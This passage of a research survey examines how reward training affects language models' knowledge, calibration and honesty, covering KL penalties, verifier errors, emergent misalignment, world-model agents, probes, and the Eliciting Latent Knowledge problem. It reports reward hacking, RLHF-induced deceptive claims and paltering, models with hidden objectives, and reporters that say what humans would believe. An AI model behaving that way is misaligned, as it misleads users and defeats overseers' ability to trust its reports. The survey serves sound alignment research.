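Unlike the larger studies above, this one both varied the KL coefficient and counted hacks. Each test question had its own accepted wrong answer. Without a KL penalty, training reduced the wrong share of accepted answers by 10.4 percentage points, and the model reached 98% accuracy. At β = 0.3, the wrong share did not change, and accuracy was 82%. The penalty prevented the reduction in wrong answers that the shared parameters otherwise produced.

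Part of the lost accuracy follows from the formula for the optimum. At β = 0.3, a right answer that starts with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 22%. The model was tiny, so the figures will not carry over to large models. But in large models too, preserving the starting mix of right and wrong accepted answers should be useful only if training would otherwise make that mix worse.

The experiment also suggests that developers should first fix errors that are shared across questions. Li and colleagues compared two repairs to the checker that removed equal numbers of errors. Removing the wrong answer that all questions shared led to 98.7% accuracy, while removing scattered errors led to 90.9%. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points.

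Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a more general limit. Suppose a checker accepts two programs, only one of which is right. The training record would be the same whichever program was right. So if a correction based only on that record makes a program rarer when it is wrong, it also makes that program rarer when it is right. A KL penalty is such a correction, so it can't guarantee fewer hacks without losing right answers.

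The theorem covers the worst case, in which any accepted answer might be the wrong one. A good reference model usually favours right answers, so a penalty can still help on average. Moya and colleagues show that a guarantee is possible if someone checks some of the accepted responses to see whether they are actually correct. In their language-model experiment, accuracy fell as the reward rose, until a correction based on such checks reversed the decline.

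### Defences against emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared ways to prevent this during training. Their misalignment tests all used supervised fine-tuning, not reward training.

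The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on subtly harmful answers in one of four subjects, then asked the models general questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge the replies. One defence was a KL penalty towards the original model with a weight of 0.1. Another was to mix in harmless instructions and answers, amounting to 5% of the training data. The researchers either drew these at random or selected them. To select them, they compared each answer's log loss under deliberately misaligned models and under the original model, then kept the answers with the largest relative gap, leaving out refusals. The table gives the percentage of misaligned replies to general questions from the 7-billion-parameter model.

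| Harmful subject | No defence | KL penalty | Random examples | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The KL penalty reduced misalignment by 90% to 92%, although the paper's discussion gives the figure as about 95%. Selected examples reduced it by 94% on average. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the KL penalty did better than selected examples in three of the four subjects. In the smaller model, at most about 2% of replies were incoherent with the KL penalty, compared with 11% to 15% with selected examples.

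The KL penalty did worse when the model had to learn something very different from its previous behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues wrote algebra problems with swapped operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% on these problems, and selected examples did not lower those scores. With the KL penalty, the model scored 0% or 1%, no better than before training. But on questions in Faroese, which the original model could not answer at all, the penalized model scored 45%, compared with 42% for ordinary fine-tuning.

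The complete failure on algebra is surprising for such a small penalty weight. If the original model gave the right token a probability of one in a thousand, the best trade-off between log loss and a penalty weighted at 0.1 would still give that token about 97%. The failure may be due more to how the penalty was scaled, or to too little training, than to the objective itself. Each score also comes from a single run.

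Kaczér and colleagues also ran one small test with reward training, but it measured learning and not misalignment. A 3-billion-parameter model started at 66% accuracy on grade-school mathematics. Its accuracy rose to 91% without a penalty and to 88% with β = 0.1, but fell to 61% with β = 1. Alternating the reward training with supervised batches of random harmless examples, at a rate of 20%, raised accuracy to 94%. This method resembles mixing in pretraining data, except that the added text is instructions and good answers rather than ordinary documents.

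### Which text the model predicts

In both Countdown-Code and the misalignment experiments, changing the training text had a large effect while the loss function stayed the same. Removing 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples prevented nearly all the cheating, and choosing harmless examples by their log loss reduced misalignment more than choosing them at random.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) report a related result from older versions of Anthropic's Claude. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

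These comparisons vary the training data but not the loss, so they can't establish which matters more. They do suggest that developers shouldn't assume a log-loss term will protect a model no matter what text it covers. Kaczér and colleagues didn't test ordinary web text, but they propose searching a large pretraining corpus for the examples that best prevent misalignment.

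## Agents trained to predict their environment while earning reward

Every command an agent issues produces a result, so agents generate their own text to predict. A world model is a network trained to predict the next observation from the current state and the agent's action. For an agent working on a computer, the state is the session so far, the action might be a command to list a folder, and the observation is what the computer prints.

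Developers can train one network on both prediction and reward, as in ECHO, or they can keep the predictor separate and use reward to train only the network that chooses actions. Separation protects the predictor's calibration better, because reward can't shift its probabilities away from the actual frequencies of outcomes. But if another network writes the agent's reports to its user, those reports can still be overconfident or false.

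### A predictor that reward does not steer

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that almost completely separates learning to predict from learning to earn reward. It learns video games and simulated robot control with three networks: a world model, a critic and an actor.

The world model learns from stored experience. It compresses each image into a set of discrete codes and keeps a running summary of the past. It uses that summary and the last action to predict the next image's codes before it receives the image. Its loss has terms for reconstructing the image, predicting the reward and whether the episode continues, and the KL divergence between the actual and predicted codes.

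The actor and critic learn from imagined experience. The world model starts from stored moments and generates sequences about 15 steps long, including predicted rewards. The critic learns to predict the total future reward, and the actor learns to choose actions that increase it. The actor then chooses actions in the real environment without planning ahead, and its new experience is added to the stored data.

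The world model is trained to predict reward, not to maximize it, so overestimating reward increases its loss. Hafner and colleagues also mix 1% of a uniform distribution into the predicted code probabilities, so that no code has a probability of zero. They did this to stabilize training, but it also limits overconfidence.

The separation is incomplete, because the actor determines which experience the world model learns from. The actor can also exploit the world model's mistakes. If the world model wrongly predicts a reward for walking into a wall, the actor will learn in imagined practice to walk into walls, until real experience corrects the prediction. A reward model trained only once on human preferences is not corrected in this way.

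Hafner and colleagues ran two ablations on 14 tasks. In one, they stopped the gradients of reward and value prediction from shaping the world model's internal representations, and in the other, they stopped the gradients of image reconstruction. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, which uses no information about the task, so representations learned almost entirely from prediction were good enough for earning reward. But the ablations compared task scores, so they don't show whether the reward-related gradients made the predictions less accurate.

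### One network that predicts and acts

Most work on language-model agents uses a single network. Shrivastava and colleagues compared GRPO with ECHO, which adds a log loss for predicting the computer's output. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved in one attempt, first on held-out tasks similar to the training tasks and then on TerminalBench-2.0, a harder public benchmark.

| Starting model | Held-out: before | GRPO | ECHO | TerminalBench: before | GRPO | ECHO |
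|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.2 | 54.9 | 63.7 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with expert demonstrations | 38.5 | 63.5 | 73.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.3 | 60.3 | 65.0 | 4.3 | 5.2 | 10.8 |

The doubling on TerminalBench is based on few successes. Across five attempts at each of 89 tasks, the 8B model went from 12 successes to 23 and the 14B model from 23 to 48. The model with expert demonstrations gained one success.

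They also measured how well the models predicted the computer's output in 2,168 sessions generated by a larger model. GRPO alone barely changed the log loss, even without a KL penalty. For the 14B model, ECHO lowered it from 0.24 to 0.07 on the held-out tasks and from 0.39 to 0.31 on less familiar ones. Reward training alone had done little damage to this ability, so the predictive term mainly improved it rather than preserving it.

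The predictive term worked well with a weight λ of 0.01 to 0.05, but at 0.2 some agents collapsed into sessions whose output was easy to predict and useless for the task. The collapse probably came through the shared parameters, because the loss applies to the output only after the agent has chosen the command and so does not directly favour predictable commands.

Lu and colleagues reduce the weight on the predictive objective as the agent improves. The weight is one minus the average fraction of the maximum reward that the agent earns on a task, so an agent that earns 90% of the maximum gets a weight of 0.1. They also apply the objective only to the results of actions about which the model was relatively uncertain. With GRPO, the method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 70.0% to 77.9% in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and from 60.6% to 68.6% in a simulated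 web shop. With a stronger algorithm and a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain in ALFWorld was one percentage point. This schedule suits an agent that needs help learning, but it would preserve calibration poorly because the predictive term fades as the agent learns to earn reward reliably.

Agents can also learn to predict their environment before reward training. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, models tried alternatives to an expert's actions and learned to predict the results before they imitated the expert. Compared with imitation alone, this raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success in ALFWorld from 80.5% to 85.9%, and from 63.3% to 78.1% in unfamiliar settings. The advantage remained after later GRPO training, though it sometimes narrowed.

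### What fine-tuning on actions alone does

The clearest loss of predictive ability comes from supervised fine-tuning rather than reward training. Developers usually fine-tune agents on recorded sessions with log loss on the agent's commands but not on the computer's replies. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models this way on 50,000 sessions, and the models became worse at predicting the replies in other sessions. Including the replies in the loss prevented this.

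Their measurements also indicate how much one objective affects another through shared parameters. At the start, the gradients for commands and replies pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83, but within 20 steps the similarity had fallen to about zero. From then on, a small step that improved the prediction of commands had almost no first-order effect on the prediction of replies. A developer therefore can't count on one kind of prediction to maintain another, even within the same session.

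The two fine-tuned versions solved similar numbers of tasks before Zhang and colleagues trained both with the same GRPO procedure, which had no predictive term. After that training, the 4B model that had learned to predict replies solved 7.2% of TerminalBench-2.0 tasks in one attempt, compared with 5.6% for the other version. At 8B, the model that had learned to predict replies did slightly worse with one attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but better with 16 (27.0% against 23.6%). Learning to predict replies also meant that the model changed less during reward training and kept its probability spread over more options, mainly for details such as file paths and command options. This partly protects against the collapse that expected reward encourages, but nobody checked whether the remaining uncertainty matched the agent's chance of success.

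Adding ECHO's loss during reward training gave mixed results in the same study. The 8B model fine-tuned on commands alone succeeded in one attempt 9.6% of the time with ECHO and 12.3% without it. *Model What Matters* (2026) likewise reports that predicting whole observations sometimes does worse than plain reward training, and gets steadier gains by predicting only the parts useful for later decisions. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the agent first identifies the questions it needs answered before acting, and training builds the prediction targets from evidence about those questions across many sessions. Both methods give up some general prediction to improve decisions.

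### Whether better prediction causes the gains

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the content of the predictions matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict the next observation in ALFWorld and rewarded predictions that were similar to the real one. A second model was rewarded for matching a real observation from a different moment, so its targets were usually wrong. A third received a random reward of 0 or 1. None of the models was rewarded for completing tasks.

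| Training | Correct predictions | Solved in one attempt | Solved in at least one of 64 | Solved in one attempt, no list of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 9.0% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 14.5% |
| Random reward | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 14.3% |

When the prompt listed the actions available at each step of a task (the first three columns of results), the model trained on true observations had the best single-attempt results, but most of its gain did not depend on the observations being true. Without the list, it did worse than both controls.

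Much of the improvement came from simpler habits. With the list, the share of steps with no action carried out fell from 63% to between 14% and 20% in all three trained models, and the models repeated themselves far less. Random rewards can't teach a model which actions are valid, so training must have strengthened tendencies the models already had.

This study did not combine prediction with a task reward, so it doesn't show that ECHO's gains have the same cause. Comparing ECHO with GRPO controls for ordinary reward training, but the comparison doesn't include a version of ECHO trained on mismatched output. That version would show how much of ECHO's gain over GRPO depends on learning what commands do.

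### Predictions that the agent states

Some agents write down what they expect to happen, which makes this work more relevant to honesty and calibration. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compared an agent's reasoning before and after training it as a world model. Among explicit predictions of the computer's response, the share that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. This measures whether the predictions were true, not whether they were calibrated.

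The way developers train these predictions can work against calibration. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), the model earns reward for accurate predictions before training on tasks. Che and colleagues, who used a version of this method, explain that the reward is the similarity between the predicted and actual text. If a command succeeds 60% of the time, such a reward favours making the same best guess every time over predicting success 60% of the time.

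*WMLLM* (2026) has an agent predict the consequences of a proposed solution before trying it, and includes the prediction error in the learning signal. As with rewards for stated confidence, the agent could gain by choosing solutions with predictable but poor results.

*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model both to act and to write summaries of what may happen next. Training reduces the divergence between the model's distribution over summaries and a target distribution, which the model builds from the actual next step and its own later predictions. Like log loss, this objective favours matching frequencies, but errors in the later predictions carry over into the targets.

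None of these studies seems to have measured whether an agent's stated confidence matched its success rate, or whether its reports matched what it internally represented. One transcript from Che and colleagues suggests why the second question matters. A model trained on mismatched observations wrote that heating an apple in the microwave would not work, tried it anyway, and succeeded. At 710 fixed decision points, the models trained on true and mismatched observations differed greatly in which next observation they rated more likely, yet chose similar actions after reasoning. Evidently, an agent's predictions can be wrong with little effect on its actions, and rewarding task completion would do little to correct such errors.

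### What reward alone requires a model to know

The theory of value equivalence explains how this can happen. Reinforcement learning often estimates how good a state is by adding the immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state, a calculation called a Bellman update. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) defines two models as value equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and value functions.

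Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to state X 60% of the time and state Y 40% of the time. If both states have a value of 5 and the discount is 0.9, the action's value is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. A model that predicts X with certainty gives the same value, so the agent can plan equally well with it even though its predictions are badly calibrated.

Grimm presents this as an advantage, because a network with limited capacity can use a simpler model without losing performance. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) makes the same point about models that ignore whatever is unrelated to the task. Ignoring those details is also a risk for an agent that reports to people, since users may ask about facts that never affected its reward.

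A model can be wrong in fewer ways when it must give correct updates for more value functions. If the set also includes a value function that is 1 in state X and 0 elsewhere, the correct update is 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.54, but the overconfident model gives 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Only a model with the right probability for X gives the correct update.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about agents with many goals. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of as many as n successive steps, and that achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

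$$
\bigl|\hat{P}-P\bigr|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}
$$

The proof recovers the estimate from the agent's choices between either-or goals. Suppose the agent can aim for an action to lead to X at most k times in 100 attempts, or more than k times. If the true probability is 60%, a competent agent will switch from "more than k" to "at most k" as k rises past about 60, so the probability can be read from the value of k at which it switches.

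For P = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.23 when n = 11 and 0.07 when n = 101. These bounds hold however the developer trained the agent, so reward on a wide enough range of long tasks must produce accurate predictive information, even without a predictive loss.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If P is one in a thousand, the permitted error at n = 101 is almost five times P, so a highly competent agent can still be badly wrong about rare accidents. A predictive loss also gives little weight to rare events, but it penalizes errors about them whether or not they affect the agent's goals.

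The theorem also doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of one action. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind needn't reveal anything about the probabilities. Reward training on single questions resembles this case. The best answer to the earlier question is A whether A is right 51% or 99% of the time, so a model can learn to choose A without tracking how likely A is to be right.

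In experiments with a simulated environment of 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate probabilities even though the agents failed completely at some goals. The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents with only a partial view. Richens and colleagues stress that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Their method infers probabilities from the agent's choices among goals, so it would work equally well on an agent that lied about those probabilities when asked.

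### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose avoiding the problem by not training the predictor to pursue goals. Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without acting in it. Its intended uses include research on how to build more capable systems safely. An agent anchored to a Bayesian imitator, by contrast, is still trained with reward.

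The proposal includes several measures to keep the system from becoming an agent. One is a fixed training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world. DreamerV3's predictor learns from situations that its actor chose, and an agent under WMLLM can influence the outcomes it has to predict. A fixed objective removes that influence. Another is to ask the system only counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody read its answer, which removes any advantage from predictions that come true because people act on them.

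Log loss on a fixed set of outcomes encourages such a system to be calibrated, without encouraging it to please its users. The system would still learn common misconceptions from human writing, unless its training distinguishes what people say from what is true.

Another difficulty is that agents trained without an explicit world model may advance faster than accurate predictive models of complex environments, which Richens and colleagues consider a reasonable expectation. Their theorem offers a possible solution, which is to extract a predictive model from the capable agent itself. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent got better at long tasks, which is also when oversight matters most. So far, they have demonstrated extraction only in small simulated environments, and they leave scalable methods for future work.

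Separating the predictor from the agent also stops protecting people once the agent learns from the predictor's outputs. If a developer trained an agent on a Scientist AI's decisions to approve or reject the agent's plans, the Scientist AI's parameters would not change. But the agent would learn to find plans that the Scientist AI wrongly rates as safe, much as the models in Gao and colleagues' experiments learned to exploit fixed reward models.

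## Measurements of internal knowledge before and after reward training

The experiments so far judged models mainly by their outputs. If a model says Australia's capital is Sydney after reward training, that answer doesn't show whether training erased the fact that it is Canberra or only changed what the model says. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers examine activations, the numbers each layer of the model computes for each input token.

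### Probes and patching

A linear probe is a formula that estimates one property, such as truth, from a model's activations. Researchers can build one by averaging a layer's activations over a set of true statements and subtracting the average over false ones. Suppose a layer had only two numbers per token, averaging (2, 5) for true statements and (−1, 5) for false ones. The difference is (3, 0), so the probe uses only the first number. A new statement with activations (1, 7) scores 3 × 1 + 0 × 7 = 3, which the logistic function converts to a 95% probability of being true.

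A probe can find information that the network never uses. Patching tests whether the network uses the information, by copying an activation from one run into another and checking whether the output changes. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, gave models pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France" and asked whether each statement was true. They recorded the activations for both, then ran the false statement again, replacing the activation at one layer and token with its counterpart from the true statement. If the model now leaned towards "TRUE", that layer and token carried knowledge that affected the answer. Repeating this for every layer and token maps where the model stores the fact.

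Probe results depend on how researchers fit the probe. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance. If so, a probe that works on one style of statement may fail on another. Results also depend on whether researchers refit the probe after training. An accurate refitted probe shows that some direction still separates true from false statements, but researchers need to test the old probe to learn whether the original direction still does. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding by Nabi that GRPO preserved the accuracy of a refitted probe but rotated its direction.

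### Facts and truth directions after post-training

Du and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their instruct versions, the chat models that the developers released. On seven sets of statements, the maps of the Llama base and instruct models had correlations of 0.98 to 0.998, and the Mistral maps were similarly close. One of the seven sets came from text used to fine-tune some of the models.

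These correlations probably overstate the similarity. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set every value in the lower half of each map's range to zero. The influential activations were concentrated at a few tokens, so the maps shared many zeros, which raises the correlation. Individual values still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Patching activations between models revealed a change that was not visible in the maps. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but activations from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Du and colleagues conclude that the old representations still function and post-training adds new ones.

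They then built truth probes on five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. The table gives the probes' accuracy for Llama in per cent.

| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on instruct model | Base probe on instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translation | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animal classes | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
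| Chemical elements | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| General facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The probe trained on the base model worked about as well on the instruct model as the instruct model's own probe did. Adding the base model's truth direction to the instruct model's activations also flipped the instruct model's "TRUE" and "FALSE" answers about as effectively as adding the instruct model's own truth direction.

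Unlike the truth direction, the refusal direction changed during post-training. The instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. When the researchers removed the instruct model's own refusal direction, it refused 1%, but when they removed the base model's refusal direction, it still refused 95%. The same kind of test can therefore detect such a change, which makes the stability of the truth direction more convincing.

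Changes in confidence remained unexplained. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, spread out or sharpen the model's probabilities without changing their order, much like a temperature setting. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so changes in these neurons don't seem to explain why chat models are often overconfident.

This study can't show what preserved the truth direction. The instruct models had gone through all of their developers' post-training stages, and the study did not vary a KL penalty or a pretraining mix. It also included models with only supervised fine-tuning, but other groups had trained those on different data, so comparing them with the instruct models doesn't isolate the effect of reward training.

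### Isolating reward training and the KL penalty

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) compares public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from successive training stages to test whether a probe can recover information given in the prompt. Probe accuracy rose from 79% to 95% during supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off through preference training and RLVR. In a separate run that rewarded a related model for writing code, the model's own recall fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps, while the accuracy of refitted probes showed no trend. The paper notes that the lack of a trend doesn't prove the information stayed constant.

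*Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (2026) comes closest to testing anchoring directly. It varied β, the weight of the KL penalty, and then examined the networks' internal states. The networks learned in artificial settings where several answers earned the same reward. With β at 0.04 or more, they kept the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers, as the formula for the optimum predicts. Without a penalty, they settled on one answer from each equally rewarded group, whatever text came before. For GRPO, the change between these behaviors happened somewhere between β = 0.003 and β = 0.02. In the networks trained without a penalty, the researchers could still decode predictive information that the networks no longer used to choose answers.

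In these settings, the penalty determined whether the network acted on what it represented, but much of the representation survived either way. *Honesty Is a Race* reports similar evidence from models that reward training had reduced to giving the same verdict every time. A probe fitted before that training could still recover the truth from them.

### Claims that stop following beliefs

Reward training can also weaken the link between what a model believes and what it tells a user. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated shop, where an assistant has information about the features of three products and the customer sees only the prices. The customer asks for a feature, such as an OLED screen. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked it, or nothing either way. They compared two Llama models before and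 after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. The table gives the percentage of replies that claimed the product had the feature.

| Assistant's information | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Unspecified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

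To measure belief, Liang and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question and took the probability of the first token of its answer. A second language model classified what the first had claimed to the customer. Their "Bullshit Index" is one minus the absolute correlation between belief and claim. It is 1 when claims are uncorrelated with beliefs, and 0 when claims follow beliefs exactly or exactly reverse them, as a consistent liar's would. RLHF raised the index by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

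They conclude that the model had mostly stopped reporting the truth rather than become confused about it. This is plausible because the relevant facts were in the prompt. But they measure belief by asking the model a question, so training could change the answer without changing the internal representation, as with the MASK benchmark.

Paltering, or misleading someone with literally true statements, rose by 57.8% in the shop, and its estimated harm to the customer's purchase, per reply, nearly doubled. A truthfulness test that only checks for false statements would miss this kind of dishonesty.

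A KL penalty of ordinary size would not necessarily prevent such a shift. The rise from 11.8% to 67.9% multiplies the odds of a false claim by about 16. At the KL-regularized optimum with β = 0.1, a reward advantage of about 0.28 for the false claim would produce that increase. Liang and colleagues did not vary a KL penalty or a pretraining mix, so their results don't show whether either would have helped.

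### Why accurate prediction need not produce honest reports

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why a model could predict perfectly and still report falsely. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a sequence of actions. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering to forecast the footage correctly.

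The developer then adds a "reporter", a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply reliable answers only for cases they understand, so the developer trains the reporter on those. Two different kinds of reporter would fit this training perfectly. One, the direct translator, puts what the predictor represents into words. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the footage. If the diamond is stolen but the footage fools people into thinking it is safe, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

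If the labels are all correct, both give the same answers on every training case, so they have the same loss. If the people labelling the cases make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss, because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work even in the worst case, and they reject this one because training could find the human simulator, though they don't claim that it would.

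Keeping a log-loss term during reward training doesn't solve the problem, because more accurate forecasts of the footage would improve the predictor without favouring either reporter. Log loss on human writing may even favour the human simulator, since it trains the model to predict what a person would write.

The truth probe results are ambiguous in the same way. People rarely disagree about which country a city is in, so a direction for "true" and a direction for "what people accept as true" would give the same results on Du and colleagues' statements. Common misconceptions, like those in TruthfulQA, would be a better test.

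### Learning from the model's own outputs

Reward training may preserve knowledge without any added predictive loss because the model learns from its own outputs (on-policy training). In *Retaining by Doing* (2026), Chen, Razin and colleagues trained models on one of three tasks and measured the average change in accuracy on others. The supervised models learned from correct answers written by a larger Llama model, and the others learned through GRPO. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

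| Model | Trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
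| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The KL penalty was not the main reason, since results with β = 0.05 and with no penalty were similar, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions. Supervised training on correct answers from the model's initial version still caused severe forgetting, but collecting new answers from the current model at the start of each pass largely prevented it.

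Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found little forgetting when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct without a KL penalty. They propose that reward training tends to find the solution closest to the original model. In a small network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even, the best predictor of forgetting was the forward KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task (R² = 0.96). The network forgot less when it still assigned high probability to the original model's answers. The relationship was weaker in language models (R² = 0.71).

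Others dispute this explanation. Chen and colleagues found that KL divergence did not always predict forgetting in their experiments. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares circuits, the sets of components inside a network that carry out a task. Reward training preserved the original circuits better than supervised training did, even though it changed the model's outputs more, as measured by KL divergence. A small change in outputs therefore does not reliably show that the model's internals are intact.

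Log loss by itself does not seem to cause the forgetting. In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) taught a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters to solve jigsaw puzzles, which it could not do before. They then retested its ability to locate objects from descriptions, on which it had originally scored 88.8%. It scored 88.4% after reward training and 6.1% after supervised training on answers alone. After supervised training on solutions that the model had generated during reward training, it scored 84.6%. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) also attributes forgetting to training data that differ too much from what the model would produce itself.

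These findings fit the pretraining-mix experiments, where reward training without added text hardly changed knowledge scores, but fit less well with the CARE-RFT experiments, where reward training without a KL penalty clearly lowered TruthfulQA scores. Shenfeld and colleagues drew their conclusion from six benchmarks as a group, including TruthfulQA, which could hide a decline on one of them. They also started from an instruction-tuned model, whereas the CARE-RFT runs started from base models.

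### Forgetting within reward training

Models can also forget how to solve problems they are being trained on. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, November 2026) tracked success rates on individual problems during GRPO without a KL penalty, and compared each problem's current rate with its best so far. For Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, the best rates averaged 28.2 percentage points above the starting rates, but the model had lost 17.5 of those points by the end of training. The overall score still rose, so an ordinary benchmark would have shown only improvement.

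The cause appears to be that the training data change as the model changes. GRPO gets no training signal from problems the model always or never solves, so the set of problems that contribute to training keeps changing, as do the answers being reinforced. To isolate this effect, the researchers saved the successful solutions from reward training and used them for supervised training, either in the original order or shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons.

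To reduce this forgetting, they added a predictive term, log loss on the model's own earlier correct solutions, with a weight of 0.1. In the example above, this reduced the lost points from 17.5 to 4.5 and raised the final success rate from 34.4% to 41.3%. Forgetting fell in seven of eight settings. In the eighth, the model had stopped improving early under ordinary training and had little to forget.

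A KL penalty preserved the ability to solve most of the programming problems that the base model could solve. In mathematics it was less effective than replay, and it did not reliably prevent collapse at high learning rates. Shen and colleagues point out that a penalty towards the base model can't protect skills that the model acquired later.

This shows that training on a model's own outputs is not enough to preserve everything. It doesn't contradict the on-policy studies, which mostly measured skills outside the rewarded task. The replay experiments measured problem-solving, not factual recall or calibration, and training with log loss only on correct solutions gives a model no examples of wrong answers.

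### Honesty training on a model's own mistakes

Preserving knowledge can also conflict with teaching honesty. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li studied a method that trains a model to confess to lying. In each training conversation, the model answers a factual question, is asked whether its answer was a lie, and replies truthfully. Half of the factual answers are wrong. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on two versions of this data that differed only in the source of the wrong answers. One version used mistakes the model makes, and the other used wrong answers it never gives.

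They then asked factual questions that the original model had answered correctly. The model trained on foreign mistakes got 48% wrong, compared with 11% for the model trained on its own mistakes. The write-up gives the original model's error rate as 9% in one place and essentially zero in another, so training on its own mistakes added between 2 and 11 percentage points.

But honesty transferred less well when the model was trained on its own mistakes than on foreign ones. In one test, the researchers instructed the models to argue for a given answer and conceal any error. The model trained on foreign mistakes confessed 48 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones. The difference was 5 points for the model trained on its own mistakes, about the same as without training. The two models also differed widely when they played a tutor with a hidden objective, such as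 obtaining the user's email address, and the researchers asked about it afterwards.

Chaurasia and colleagues tested whether the model failed to learn to confess because it believed its own mistakes. Training on its rare mistakes worked no better than training on its frequent ones, so strength of belief alone probably doesn't explain the gap. All the results come from one model, mostly with one random seed.

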